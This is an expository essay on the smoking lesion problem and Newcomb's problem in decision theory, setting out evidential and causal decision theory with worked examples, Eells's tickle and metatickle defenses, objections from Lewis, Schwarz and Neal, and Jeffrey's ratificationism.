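# The smoking lesion problem and the tickle defense of evidential decision theory

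## The smoking lesion case and why it counts against evidential decision theory

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. In it, some people have a lesion, a bodily defect that both inclines them to smoke and gives them cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and mildly pleasant, and it doesn't affect who has the lesion or who gets cancer. An agent who knows all this, but doesn't know whether she has the lesion, is deciding whether to smoke.

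Most people think she may as well smoke. But evidential decision theory (EDT), one of the two main theories of rational choice, seems to favor abstaining, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Under its rival, causal decision theory (CDT), she should smoke. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan presents the problem as typical of the examples on which the case against EDT rests.

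In reality smoking causes lung cancer, but the smoking lesion story has a historical model. In the 1950s the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, a heavy smoker, refused to accept that the correlation between cigarettes and lung cancer showed causation. Fisher (1957), in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, suggested instead that a pre-cancerous condition might lead people to smoke, or that genes might influence both smoking and cancer. Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, then supported the genetic explanation with records of German twins. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 24% of the identical pairs and 51% of the fraternal ones, so genes probably do affect who smokes. But for the hypothesis to hold, the same genes would also have to cause cancer. Later research went against Fisher. StatsChat (2013), a New Zealand statistics blog, recounts that experiments on animals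 showed smoking could cause cancer, and that studies of twins and of measured genotypes found genetic differences too small to explain the correlation.

Tobacco companies also promoted the genetic story. According to the lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. If EDT is right, they may have been wrong, because a smoker who fully believed the story would apparently still have had reason to quit.

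### The two rules and a worked example

In both theories, an agent chooses among several acts, and exactly one of several possible states of the world is actual. She assigns a desirability, D, to each combination of act and state, and a probability, P, to each state. Both theories score an act by averaging the desirabilities of its possible results, weighted by probability, but they differ in which probabilities they use.

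EDT, which Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, uses the probability of each state *given the act*. For two states, the formula that Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out for the value of an act A is:

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × D(A & S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × D(A & S₂)

This measures how good the news would be if the agent learned that she was going to do A. CDT drops the condition and uses the plain probability of each state:

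U(A) = P(S₁) × D(A & S₁) + P(S₂) × D(A & S₂)

The states in the second formula must be ones that the act cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why with a student who reasons that she needn't study, because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. She mistakenly treats passing as a fixed state, when studying affects whether she passes. A causal theorist would have her consider states such as "I will pass only if I study", which describe how the result depends on what she does.

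When the states are properly described, the two rules usually agree. Studying, for example, is evidence that you will pass an exam and also helps you pass it. The rules can disagree when an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause, usually because a common cause produces both the act and the thing it is evidence for.

Suppose, then, that smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer costs her 100. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and no one else does. Her desirabilities are these:

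| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −99 | 1 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

Half the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke; of those who don't, 20% smoke. So 40% of the population are smokers with the lesion and 10% are smokers without it, which means that four smokers in five have the lesion: P(lesion | smoke) = 0.8. By the same reasoning P(lesion | abstain) = 0.2. If the agent takes these figures as her own probabilities, the values under EDT are:

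V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−99) + 0.2 × 1 = −79

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

Abstaining wins by 59. For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that she has the lesion, whatever it may be:

U(smoke) = q × (−99) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 100q

U(abstain) = q × (−100) + (1 − q) × 0 = −100q

Smoking wins by exactly 1, and q drops out of the comparison.

EDT can recommend abstaining even when the lesion is uncommon and the correlation weak. With these stakes, abstaining has the higher evidential value whenever P(lesion | smoke) exceeds P(lesion | abstain) by more than one percentage point. In *Decision*, Jeffrey works through Fisher's hypothesis, on which, he writes, smoking is "bad news for smokers but not bad for their health". He uses milder numbers, with a probability of cancer of 9.3% for a smoker who continues and 2.5% for one who quits, and quitting still has the higher evidential value.

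The EDT formula, V(A), does not distinguish a cause from a symptom. If smoking caused cancer and the conditional probabilities were the same, the calculation would give the same result. Yet in the lesion case, abstaining gives up a small pleasure and does not change the agent's chance of illness. If she found out whether she had the lesion, she would prefer to smoke either way, since −99 is better than −100 and 1 is better than 0.

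### Newcomb's problem

The smoking lesion problem matters as much as it does because it resembles Newcomb's problem, an older and stranger puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing.

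| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent values money in proportion to its amount. Then, as Huttegger calculates:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

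EDT therefore favors one box by a wide margin. The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate, because with these payoffs one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this low threshold to describe Newcomb situations that someone could stage with present-day technology.

The case for taking both boxes rests on dominance. One act dominates another if it has the better result in every possible state. Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is in the box, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it isn't. Careless dominance reasoning misled the student who didn't study, so Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, restricts the principle to cases in which the choice of act does not causally affect the state. Newcomb's problem meets that condition because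 the predictor acted before the agent chose.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the argument with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, and it seems perverse to ignore the advice just because the friend isn't there to give it. An agent who follows EDT would even pay to avoid seeing inside the opaque box before choosing, because she would take both boxes once she saw the contents, and beforehand she regards her taking both as a sign that the box is empty.

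Those who favor taking one box point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers nearly always with a thousand. That seems like a strong reason to take one box if the aim is to get money. The usual reply is that the two-boxers could not have won a million, because their opaque boxes were empty before they chose.

Neither side has persuaded the other. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers show that, of those who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39% accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned toward taking one, and 31% gave some other answer. Respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, the gap was wider, with 73% favoring two boxes and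 21% favoring one.

### From Nozick's gene to the smoking lesion

Nozick's 1969 paper, which first put the puzzle in print, already included a medical version. In it, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of an inherited disease and would also have passed on a tendency to choose an intellectual life. The son is deciding between an academic career, which he mildly prefers, and professional baseball. Choosing the academic career would be evidence that he has the disease, but choosing baseball would not protect him from it. Nozick saw a flaw in the example, because the son's *preference* for academic life should be as strong a sign of the inherited tendency as his choosing it. If he already knows his preference, his decision gives him little further evidence about the disease. The tickle defense of EDT relies on much the same idea.

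Stalnaker (1980) introduced the smoking example three years later, in *Letter to David Lewis*, dated May 1972. He imagined a man deciding whether to smoke who gives equal credence to two explanations of the statistics linking smoking to cancer: that smoking causes cancer, and that a genetic disposition to cancer goes along with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Stalnaker proposed that the man should consider the probability of the conditional "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer", rather than the probability of cancer given that he smokes. On this proposal, the genetic explanation gives him no reason to abstain, while the causal one does, in proportion to how likely he thinks it is. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would see a reason for an act that is evidence for a good state but does not contribute to it.

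Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's suggestion in 1978. They distinguished an act's value as news (V) from its usefulness as a means (U) and argued that rational choice is based on U. Brian Skyrms reached a similar theory in 1980 without using conditionals, by averaging over the possible combinations of factors outside the agent's influence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the smoking lesion to Skyrms's 1980 work. David Lewis published another version of the causal theory in 1981. Skyrms (2016), in the *Preface to this edition* of Eells's book, recalls that these versions soon turned out to be a single theory, given some auxiliary assumptions.

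### The argument against EDT and one-boxing

The medical examples did something that Newcomb's problem could not do alone. Intuitions about the boxes conflict, so an evidentialist who takes one box can simply say that EDT has the right answer. About the less fantastic cases, Eells observes, almost everyone agrees that the right act is the one corresponding to taking both boxes. That agreement supports an argument in four steps:

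1. In the smoking lesion case, the rational choice is to smoke.
2. EDT favors abstaining, so EDT is mistaken.
3. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem rests on the same reasoning as abstaining: the agent gives up a sure gain to obtain good evidence about something she cannot affect.
4. So one-boxing is a mistake too.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the smoking case payoffs that match Newcomb's problem as closely as possible. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. In both problems, a process that the agent's act doesn't affect determines whether she gets the million, and she decides only whether to take the thousand. According to them, Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must therefore treat the two problems alike, either smoking and taking both boxes or abstaining and taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that conclusion, arguing that a predictor who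 models the agent's reasoning differs from a lesion that merely correlates with her behavior.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second is more open to objection than it looks, because EDT uses the agent's own degrees of belief, while the calculation above used population statistics. That would be fair if she knew nothing about herself that was relevant to whether she has the lesion. But a person deciding whether to smoke usually knows quite a lot that is relevant, including whether she wants to smoke.

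An evidentialist might accept the calculation and conclude that the agent should abstain. That conclusion is easy to reconcile with one-boxing, but most people find it absurd. Jeffrey, who developed EDT, rejected it and, according to Skyrms, thought that the causal theory gave the right answer. Eells kept the evidential rule but denied that it favors abstaining. In his tickle defense, he argued that the agent's knowledge of her own desires already gives her the evidence about the lesion that smoking would otherwise provide. Jeffrey instead revised the rule to require that a choice still look best on the supposition that the agent has finally made it, a view known as ratificationism. Both responses can permit smoking, but as Yudkowsky and Soares note, they can also lead to two-boxing. An evidentialist who wants to smoke and still take only the opaque box has to find some difference between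 a lesion and a predictor that matters to the evidence.

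## The tickle defense: what a smoker learns from the craving

A lesion that makes people smoke probably does so by making them want to. A person who wants a cigarette can usually tell that she does. If the craving is a sign of the lesion, noticing it gives her evidence of the lesion before she decides whether to smoke, and smoking gives her no further evidence of it. This argument is called the tickle defense. A "tickle" is a feeling that already provides the evidence the act would have given.

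Suppose that the lesion in the earlier example influences smoking only through a craving, which 87.5% of people with the lesion have and 12.5% of people without it have. Of those with the craving, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% smoke. Whether someone gives in to the craving depends on things unrelated to the lesion, such as the price of cigarettes. As before, 80% of people with the lesion smoke (0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8), and 20% of the others do.

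Now the agent notices that she has the craving. Half the population has the lesion, so seven in eight of the people with the craving have it too. That holds for smokers and abstainers alike, because 90% of people with the craving smoke whether or not they have the lesion. Her probability of having the lesion is therefore 0.875 whatever she does, and the values under EDT are:

V(smoke) = 0.875 × (−99) + 0.125 × 1 = −86.5

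V(abstain) = 0.875 × (−100) + 0.125 × 0 = −87.5

Smoking has the higher expected utility by 1, the same margin as under CDT. If she finds no craving, and smoking would still be worth 1 to her, the lesion has probability 0.125 and smoking is again better by 1, at −11.5 against −12.5. In either case, what she feels screens off the act from the lesion, so once she knows whether she has the craving, smoking gives no further evidence about the lesion.

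Neal finds this "perhaps too clever", and suspects that people who approve of smoking here are reasoning causally and bring in the tickle afterward to keep causality out of their account. Neal may well be right about how people think, but the objection to EDT was that it gives the wrong answer, and for this agent it gives the right one. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whose 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* defends EDT, holds that someone who can sense the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case, meaning one that could tell us which decision theory is correct. That is enough for an evidentialist, as long as every realistic version of the case contains a tickle.

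### Eells's general argument

Not every common cause produces a craving. In work published in 1981 and 1982, Eells therefore replaced the craving with the agent's full knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, now known as the metatickle, which was meant to apply in every common-cause case. A rational agent chooses on the basis of her beliefs and desires, so Eells reasoned that a lesion could change her choice only by changing them.

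In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) derives the result for a smoker. Let C be the lesion, A the act of smoking, S the state she fears (cancer), and T a full description of her beliefs and desires.

1. The lesion influences smoking only by way of beliefs and desires. Among people who share the same T, then, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
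2. The agent knows T, so for her P(T) = 1 and T drops out of the formula: P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
3. Independence runs both ways. If the lesion doesn't make smoking more probable, smoking doesn't make the lesion more probable: P(C | A) = P(C | not-A).
4. Smoking and cancer are connected only through the lesion. So for an agent who knows T, smoking is no evidence of cancer: P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

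Once the state is independent of the act, V and U are equal, and both theories recommend the dominant act. Eells concluded that EDT, properly applied, prescribes the same acts as CDT in the alleged counterexamples and in general, which commits him to taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

This argument rests on several assumptions. Step 1 requires that the lesion work through the agent's beliefs and desires without changing the rule by which she turns them into a choice. Step 2 requires self-knowledge. Step 4 requires a conjunctive fork, in which the two effects of a common cause are independent of each other once we know whether the cause is present. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), rebuilt the defense without this last requirement, using assumptions about rational deliberation instead of causality. Armendt, in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), points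 out another assumption. Beliefs and desires determine what an agent chooses, but the argument is about what she does, so any slips between choice and action must not depend on the lesion in a way that favors one act.

Because all the probabilities are the agent's own, she only has to believe that these conditions hold, except for self-knowledge, which she must actually have.

### How much self-knowledge the defense needs

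A gap of just over one percentage point is enough for EDT to favor abstaining, so the tickle has to screen off almost all of the evidence. The defense can fail if a smoker's sense of their own cravings is even slightly unreliable.

Suppose the agent's reading of her craving is right 90% of the time, whether or not she has the lesion, and that smoking depends on the craving itself, not on her reading of it. Her reading is that she has a craving. Of 100 people with the same reading, 90 have the craving, and 81 of them smoke. The other 10 don't have it, and one of them smokes. So 81 of the 82 smokers have the craving, but only 9 of the 18 abstainers do. The probability of the lesion is about 0.87 if she smokes and 0.5 if she abstains, because abstaining is a sign that she misread herself. V(smoke) is then about −85.6 and V(abstain) is −50, so under EDT she should abstain.

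Better introspection helps, but it has to be very good:

| Accuracy of the reading | P(lesion) if she smokes | P(lesion) if she abstains | Favored by EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.866 | 0.500 | Abstaining |
| 99% | 0.874 | 0.813 | Abstaining |
| 99.9% | 0.875 | 0.868 | Smoking |
| 100% | 0.875 | 0.875 | Smoking |

The switch comes at about 99.85%. CDT recommends smoking in every row.

David Lewis made the general objection in his 1981 paper on causal decision theory. He granted that the defense works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes knowing one's own mind. But people are only partly rational, and Lewis thought a decision theory should also prescribe the right choices for them.

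Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, in which the agent decides with all the information she could get, including by reflecting. Real deliberation takes effort and stops early, but Huttegger considers that a matter for theories of limited rationality. This seems a fair way to compare ideals, but it doesn't help the smoker with the 90% reading, who has already reflected as well as she can and wants to know whether to light the cigarette. Huttegger also faults Eells for leaving unclear where the self-knowledge comes from, and whether it concerns the attitudes the agent starts with or those she ends up with. To fill that gap, later work models deliberation as a process in which the agent learns about herself.

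The assumption that agents know their own desires before they choose may be more plausible for a machine. Fallenstein suggests on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that an AI system would know its own utility function, and so would know whether it valued "smoking" before it chose.

An evidentialist can answer the 90% example better by questioning the stipulation that smoking follows the true craving. If the agent abstains because she has worked out the values above, her abstaining shows that she acts on such calculations. It isn't evidence about whether she misread her craving. Ahmed turns this into a proof by contradiction. Suppose EDT recommends abstaining, and the agent knows both that smoking would be worse news and that, if she abstains, it will be for that reason. Then she would learn from abstaining only that the news moved her. That has no bearing on the lesion,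 so smoking wouldn't be worse news, which contradicts the assumption.

### A desire the smoker doesn't know about

A critic of EDT can resist that proof only with a case in which a hidden desire affects the agent's choice through her reasoning. Schwarz (2021) constructs one, "Smoking Lesion 2", in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book. A gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that people with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent doesn't have the gene but doesn't know that, and she has no direct knowledge of how strong her desire is. She slightly prefers smoking and very much wants to avoid cancer.

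She believes that everyone with the gene smokes, because smoking is rational given what they want. If she abstains, she can be confident she doesn't have the gene. So under EDT she should abstain, which means giving up a harmless pleasure for nothing. Ahmed's proof doesn't apply, because she doesn't know that smoking would be worse news. Whether it would be depends on how much she minds cancer compared with going without cigarettes, which she doesn't know.

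Ahmed suggests in reply that an agent who lacked full information about her beliefs and desires couldn't apply a decision rule. Schwarz calls this "just confused", because EDT requires her to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do so reliably without being able to state them. Ahmed also suggests that she would discover the desire by deliberating, since on deciding to smoke she would become confident that she was going to. Schwarz answers that the discovery comes too late. Once she is certain that she will smoke, abstaining has probability zero and no evidential value, and until then smoking is still bad news.

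Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent, and it is hard to imagine, since we would expect a person to notice an overwhelming desire. Ahmed could fairly call it unrealistic. But the objection to EDT was that it gives clearly bad advice in a case we can understand, and, as Schwarz says, the case only has to be coherent to support that objection.

### A slip between decision and act

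A lesion could also act after the agent has decided. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a version in which it affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Suppose it makes some people smoke who have decided not to. Take 100 people who share all the agent's beliefs and desires, 50 of them with the lesion. In each group of 50, 25 decide to smoke and do, and the other 25 decide to abstain. Everyone without the lesion who decides to abstain succeeds, but 10 of those with it smoke anyway. That makes 60 smokers, 35 of them with the lesion, and 40 abstainers, 15 of them with the lesion. The probability of the lesion is 0.58 given smoking and 0.375 given abstaining, so EDT favors abstaining by about 20. More self-knowledge won't help her, because the slips don't come from anything she believes or wants.

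Eells and Sober responded that a person who expects her act to match the correlation, whatever she decides, shouldn't regard the problem as one for rational choice. If the interference is only partial, they argued, EDT goes wrong only to the extent that standards of rational choice don't apply. Armendt, who discusses van Fraassen's idea through a pair of prisoners with correlated slips, doubts that the standards apply by degrees. Even if they do, he argues, EDT still fails in a problem to which they partly apply. Armendt seems right about that, since deciding is hardly pointless in the example above, where 15 of the 25 people with the lesion who decide to abstain manage it.

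Ahmed's answer is more successful. If the agent can't be sure of carrying out her decision, then her real options are to *try* to smoke or not to try, and EDT should compare those. Of the 50 people who decide to smoke, 25 have the lesion, and the same goes for the 50 who decide to abstain. The decision is no evidence either way:

V(decide to smoke) = 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49

V(decide to abstain) = 0.2 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.8

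The 0.2 is the chance that she will smoke in spite of herself. Deciding to smoke rates higher, and Schwarz agrees that the reply works. It also answers Armendt's objection. Armendt grants for the sake of argument that self-knowledge screens off the state from the *choice*, and finds the remaining correlation only between the state and the act. The reply requires EDT to evaluate decisions, or attempts, instead of completed acts, which an evidentialist can probably accept.

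### A lesion that changes the decision rule

The lesion might also lead a person to smoke by influencing whether they follow EDT or CDT, since two people with identical beliefs and desires can choose differently if they follow different rules. Nozick discussed a case of this kind in 1969. Eells and Ahmed both rejected the possibility, for different reasons.

Ahmed argues that a realistic lesion would also cause people who had never heard of the correlation to smoke. For them EDT and CDT agree, so a preference for one rule over the other couldn't explain why they smoke. The lesion must affect them through their desires, and presumably it affects everyone else the same way. Eells argued instead that an agent who knows some decision theory will believe that her training and whatever else made her rational far outweigh any influence of the lesion on her choice of rule. Neal notes that Ahmed is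 less strict when discussing the Prisoner's Dilemma, where he accepts that a common cause could affect how people deliberate.

Neal defends the case as coherent with a story in which nobody is ignorant of the correlation. At one time everyone believed, wrongly, that smoking and cancer were correlated through a common cause. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and some didn't. Later research found that a correlation had since developed, and a randomized trial showed that smoking wasn't the cause. Interviews found no difference between smokers and abstainers in what they believed or wanted. The remaining explanation is that the two groups reason by different rules, and that people with the lesion tend toward a rule, such as CDT, that permits smoking.

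This defeats Ahmed's argument, which relied on some smokers not knowing the facts. Neal objects that Eells's argument works only if everyone has settled on the correct decision theory, and that the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows many careful people have been mistaken about that theory for decades. That seems hard to deny. A person can sincerely try to be rational, and believe that she is, yet still choose her decision rule because of something in her biology.

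Everyone in this story wants to smoke, so the agent can't take her craving as a warning, and EDT apparently implies that she should abstain. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. In Neal's comparison, you notice that people whose decisions you consider rational get cancer more often than people whose decisions you consider foolish. You would hardly expect to protect yourself by deciding foolishly.

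An evidentialist might try to extend the metatickle by assuming that the agent knows her decision rule as well as her beliefs and desires. If she already knows that she follows EDT, she has whatever evidence her rule provides about the lesion, and smoking adds nothing. But Lewis argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that an agent who hasn't yet made up her mind must be uncertain about her beliefs, her desires or the standard of rationality she will follow. If she were certain of all three, she would already know what she was going to do, and there would be no decision left to evaluate. Lewis was discussing a different puzzle, where he thought uncertainty about the standard was the most plausible of the three. If the same is true of the smoker in Neal's story, she will learn from her choice which rule she follows, and therefore something about the lesion.

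## Jeffrey's ratificationism: choosing what one would still endorse after deciding

A smoker may learn something about the lesion from her own decision, even if she examined her feelings carefully beforehand. But once she has decided, she has that evidence whether or not she lights the cigarette. Richard Jeffrey used this point to revise EDT in the early 1980s. Under his rule, the agent supposes that she has made a final decision to perform an act and asks whether she would still want to perform it. An act that passes this test is ratifiable, and ratificationism is the view that she should choose only ratifiable acts. Jeffrey's "romantic" version of the rule was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

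### Deciding and performing

The rule treats deciding on an act and performing it as separate events. The decision usually leads to the act, but in Jeffrey's examples, a person who has decided to confess to a crime might have a stroke first, and a person who has decided to keep quiet might talk after being given a truth serum. Changing one's mind isn't such a case, because the rule concerns the final decision.

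The possibility of a slip lets the agent compare acts while holding her decision fixed. Let A* be the final decision to do A. If she has decided on A, the value of doing B instead is:

V(B | A*) = P(S₁ | B & A*) × D(B & S₁) + P(S₂ | B & A*) × D(B & S₂)

In this notation, *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) defines A as ratifiable if V(A | A*) is at least as great as V(B | A*) for every alternative B. The comparison makes sense only if the agent thinks there is some chance, however small, that she will do B after deciding on A.

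Sobel calls this a revision of EDT, not a defense of it like Eells's, because it replaces the instruction to maximize V. Under the new rule, as James Joyce describes it in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, the agent first eliminates the unratifiable acts and then maximizes expected value among the rest. Khan points out that Jeffrey's argument also differs from Eells's in not mentioning common causes.

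To apply the rule to the lesion, take the original figures but let them describe decisions, so that 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of the others decide to smoke. A few people in each group fail to do what they decided, for reasons unrelated to the lesion. Then the decision is evidence about the lesion, but the performance adds nothing to it:

| | After deciding to smoke | After deciding to abstain |
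|---|---|---|
| Probability of the lesion | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of smoking | −79 | −19 |
| Value of abstaining | −80 | −20 |

Smoking is better by 1 in both columns, so it is ratifiable and abstaining isn't. The agent doesn't need to know anything about her cravings, which is an advantage over the tickle defense. Sobel reports that Eells suggested Jeffrey may have been motivated partly by a wish to cover less sophisticated agents.

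However, the rule departs considerably from EDT. It recommends smoking, at −79, over abstaining, at −20, because it leaves out the bad news that comes with the decision itself. If the agent applied ordinary EDT to the two *decisions*, she would still decide to abstain.

### Two prisoners who think alike

Jeffrey's own example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two prisoners separately, and each must confess or stay silent. The figures are years in prison, with a minus sign:

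| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing dominates. But if the prisoners are so alike that each sees their own choice as a nearly certain sign of the other's, silence has an evidential value of about −1 and confession about −4, so EDT recommends silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the case is a Newcomb problem for each prisoner, because one prisoner's silence is a sign of the other's but doesn't cause it. Jeffrey thought silence was the wrong choice.

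He got the other answer by assuming that, once a prisoner's decision is given, her act is no further evidence about the other prisoner. If she has decided to confess, the other is almost certainly confessing too, so confessing is worth about −4 and silence about −10. If she has decided on silence, the other is almost certainly silent too, so confessing is worth about 0 and silence about −1. Confessing is better in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable decision.

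Bas van Fraassen then suggested a variant in which whatever interferes with one prisoner's decision is likely to interfere with the other's in the same way. A prisoner who has decided to confess but finds herself silent would now expect the other to be silent as well. The approximate values in the two versions are:

| Decision | Act | Unrelated slips | Shared slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confess | Confess | −4 | −4 |
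| Confess | Stay silent | −10 | −1 |
| Stay silent | Stay silent | −1 | −1 |
| Stay silent | Confess | 0 | −4 |

With shared slips, silence is ratifiable and confessing isn't. Jeffrey was still sure that a prisoner should confess, so he accepted that his rule failed here. He had defended ratificationism in a 1981 article, but in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* he wrote that it gave the right solutions in many of the troublesome cases, "alas! not all". Sobel thinks he added those words at the last minute.

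Sobel doubts that the variant is plausible, although he thinks it only has to be possible to count against the rule. Each prisoner is nearly certain of doing what they decide. Only something drastic, such as a stroke, could intervene, and there is no reason to expect both prisoners to have one at the same time.

That seems right about strokes but not about truth serum, since a jailer who drugs one prisoner would probably drug the other. The serum alone would cause trouble, because a prisoner who had decided on silence and found herself confessing would suspect that both had been drugged. Confessing would then be worth about −4, and silence would be ratifiable. Confessing would be ratifiable too, but the second stage of the rule would select silence, which has the higher evidential value.

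The same thing happens with the previous section's lesion, which makes some people smoke after deciding not to. Abstaining is ratifiable because everyone who smokes despite deciding to abstain has the lesion, so given that decision, smoking is worth −99 and abstaining −37.5. If the few failures to carry out a decision to smoke have nothing to do with the lesion, smoking is ratifiable too, because given a decision to smoke, smoking is worth −49 and abstaining −50. Abstaining is then better by about 20 at the second stage, as it was under ordinary EDT.

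### Cases with no dominant act

Smoking, confessing and two-boxing are all dominant acts. Sobel argues that this is incidental to the dispute between EDT and CDT, and that philosophers would hardly have tried the tickle defense or ratificationism if they had looked at other kinds of cases early on. His example concerns a moviegoer who badly wants popcorn but is almost sure that the vendor has sold out. She believes that the theater flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly to notice consciously, when and only when there is some for sale. She is very suggestible, and expects to go to the lobby only if the signal influences her. Sobel describes the outcomes in words, and the numbers here are only illustrative:

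| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 (very good) | −10 (very bad) |
| Stay | −5 (bad) | 0 (so-so) |

Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that she will go. If she goes, the probability of popcorn is 99%, and if she stays it is 1%. Then V(go) is 9.8 and V(stay) is −0.05, so EDT recommends going to the lobby. But her overall probability of popcorn is only about 2%, which makes U(go) −9.6 and U(stay) −0.1. Sobel considers staying the only sensible course.

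Eells's defense can't correct this, even if deliberation eventually makes the state independent of the act. The moviegoer calculates that going has the higher value, so she becomes more confident that she will go and therefore that there is popcorn. By the time her act gives her no further evidence, she is nearly certain of popcorn and wants to go. Independence would guarantee the right answer only if one act were better in every state.

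Ratificationism gives the same result. If she has decided to go, popcorn is almost certainly available whether or not she gets there, and going is much better than staying. If she has decided to stay but finds herself walking to the lobby, the signal has probably overcome her decision, so going looks better here too, and only going is ratifiable. Sobel finds this kind of slip quite natural, unlike the prisoners' shared slips.

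The example is less decisive than Sobel suggests. If the moviegoer goes because of her calculation, her going isn't evidence of the signal, just as abstaining because of a calculation isn't evidence about a craving. Sobel mentions a version that avoids this problem, in which the manager is a reliable predictor who stocks popcorn to sell as much and waste as little as possible. But in that version, a moviegoer who decides by calculation to go to the lobby will probably find popcorn there, so it is no longer obvious that she should have stayed.

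In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978, no act is ratifiable. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who reliably predicts where people will be, has already settled where to look. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
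| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If she has decided to stay, Death is almost certainly in Damascus, so fleeing is worth about 9 and staying about 0. If she has decided to flee, he is almost certainly in Aleppo, so staying is worth about 10 and fleeing about −1. Jeffrey's rule therefore eliminates both acts, whereas ordinary EDT recommends staying, because it values staying at about 0 and fleeing at about −1. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, argues that an unratifiable act can still be rational when the act she would switch to is also unratifiable.

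Adding an option can make the rule recommend a bad choice where it previously recommended nothing. *Back to ratificationism?*, an earlier post on Schwarz's blog, adapts a case of Skyrms's in which a predictor has filled a white box and a black box. If she predicted that the agent would open the black box, she put $1,000,000 in the white box and $2 in the black. If she predicted the white box, she put $1,000 in the black box and $1 in the white. The agent can also open neither box and receive one cent, and if the predictor predicted that, she left both boxes empty. After deciding on either box, the agent would rather open the other. Opening neither is the only ratifiable option, even though the agent could count on at least a dollar by opening a box.

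William Harper proposed allowing the agent to choose at random. In a symmetrical Death in Damascus, tossing a coin is ratifiable. But Joyce (2009) shows in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that the coin doesn't always help, using Egan's Murder Lesion case. An agent is considering whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. A lesion, which she has with probability 0.3, makes people more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. The probability of the lesion is 0.75 if she shoots and 0.125 if she refrains, so neither act is ratifiable even under a causal definition. If she lets a coin decide, the probability stays at 0.3. Shooting is then worth 4, more than she can expect from the coin. Weirich and Joyce both note that someone could also punish her for randomizing.

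Skyrms's "nice demon" case raises the opposite difficulty, that too many acts are ratifiable. The demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose. If the prediction is correct, she gets 1 for Act 1 or 2 for Act 2, and otherwise she gets nothing. Once she has decided on either act, she prefers it to the other, so ratifiability alone doesn't tell her which to choose.

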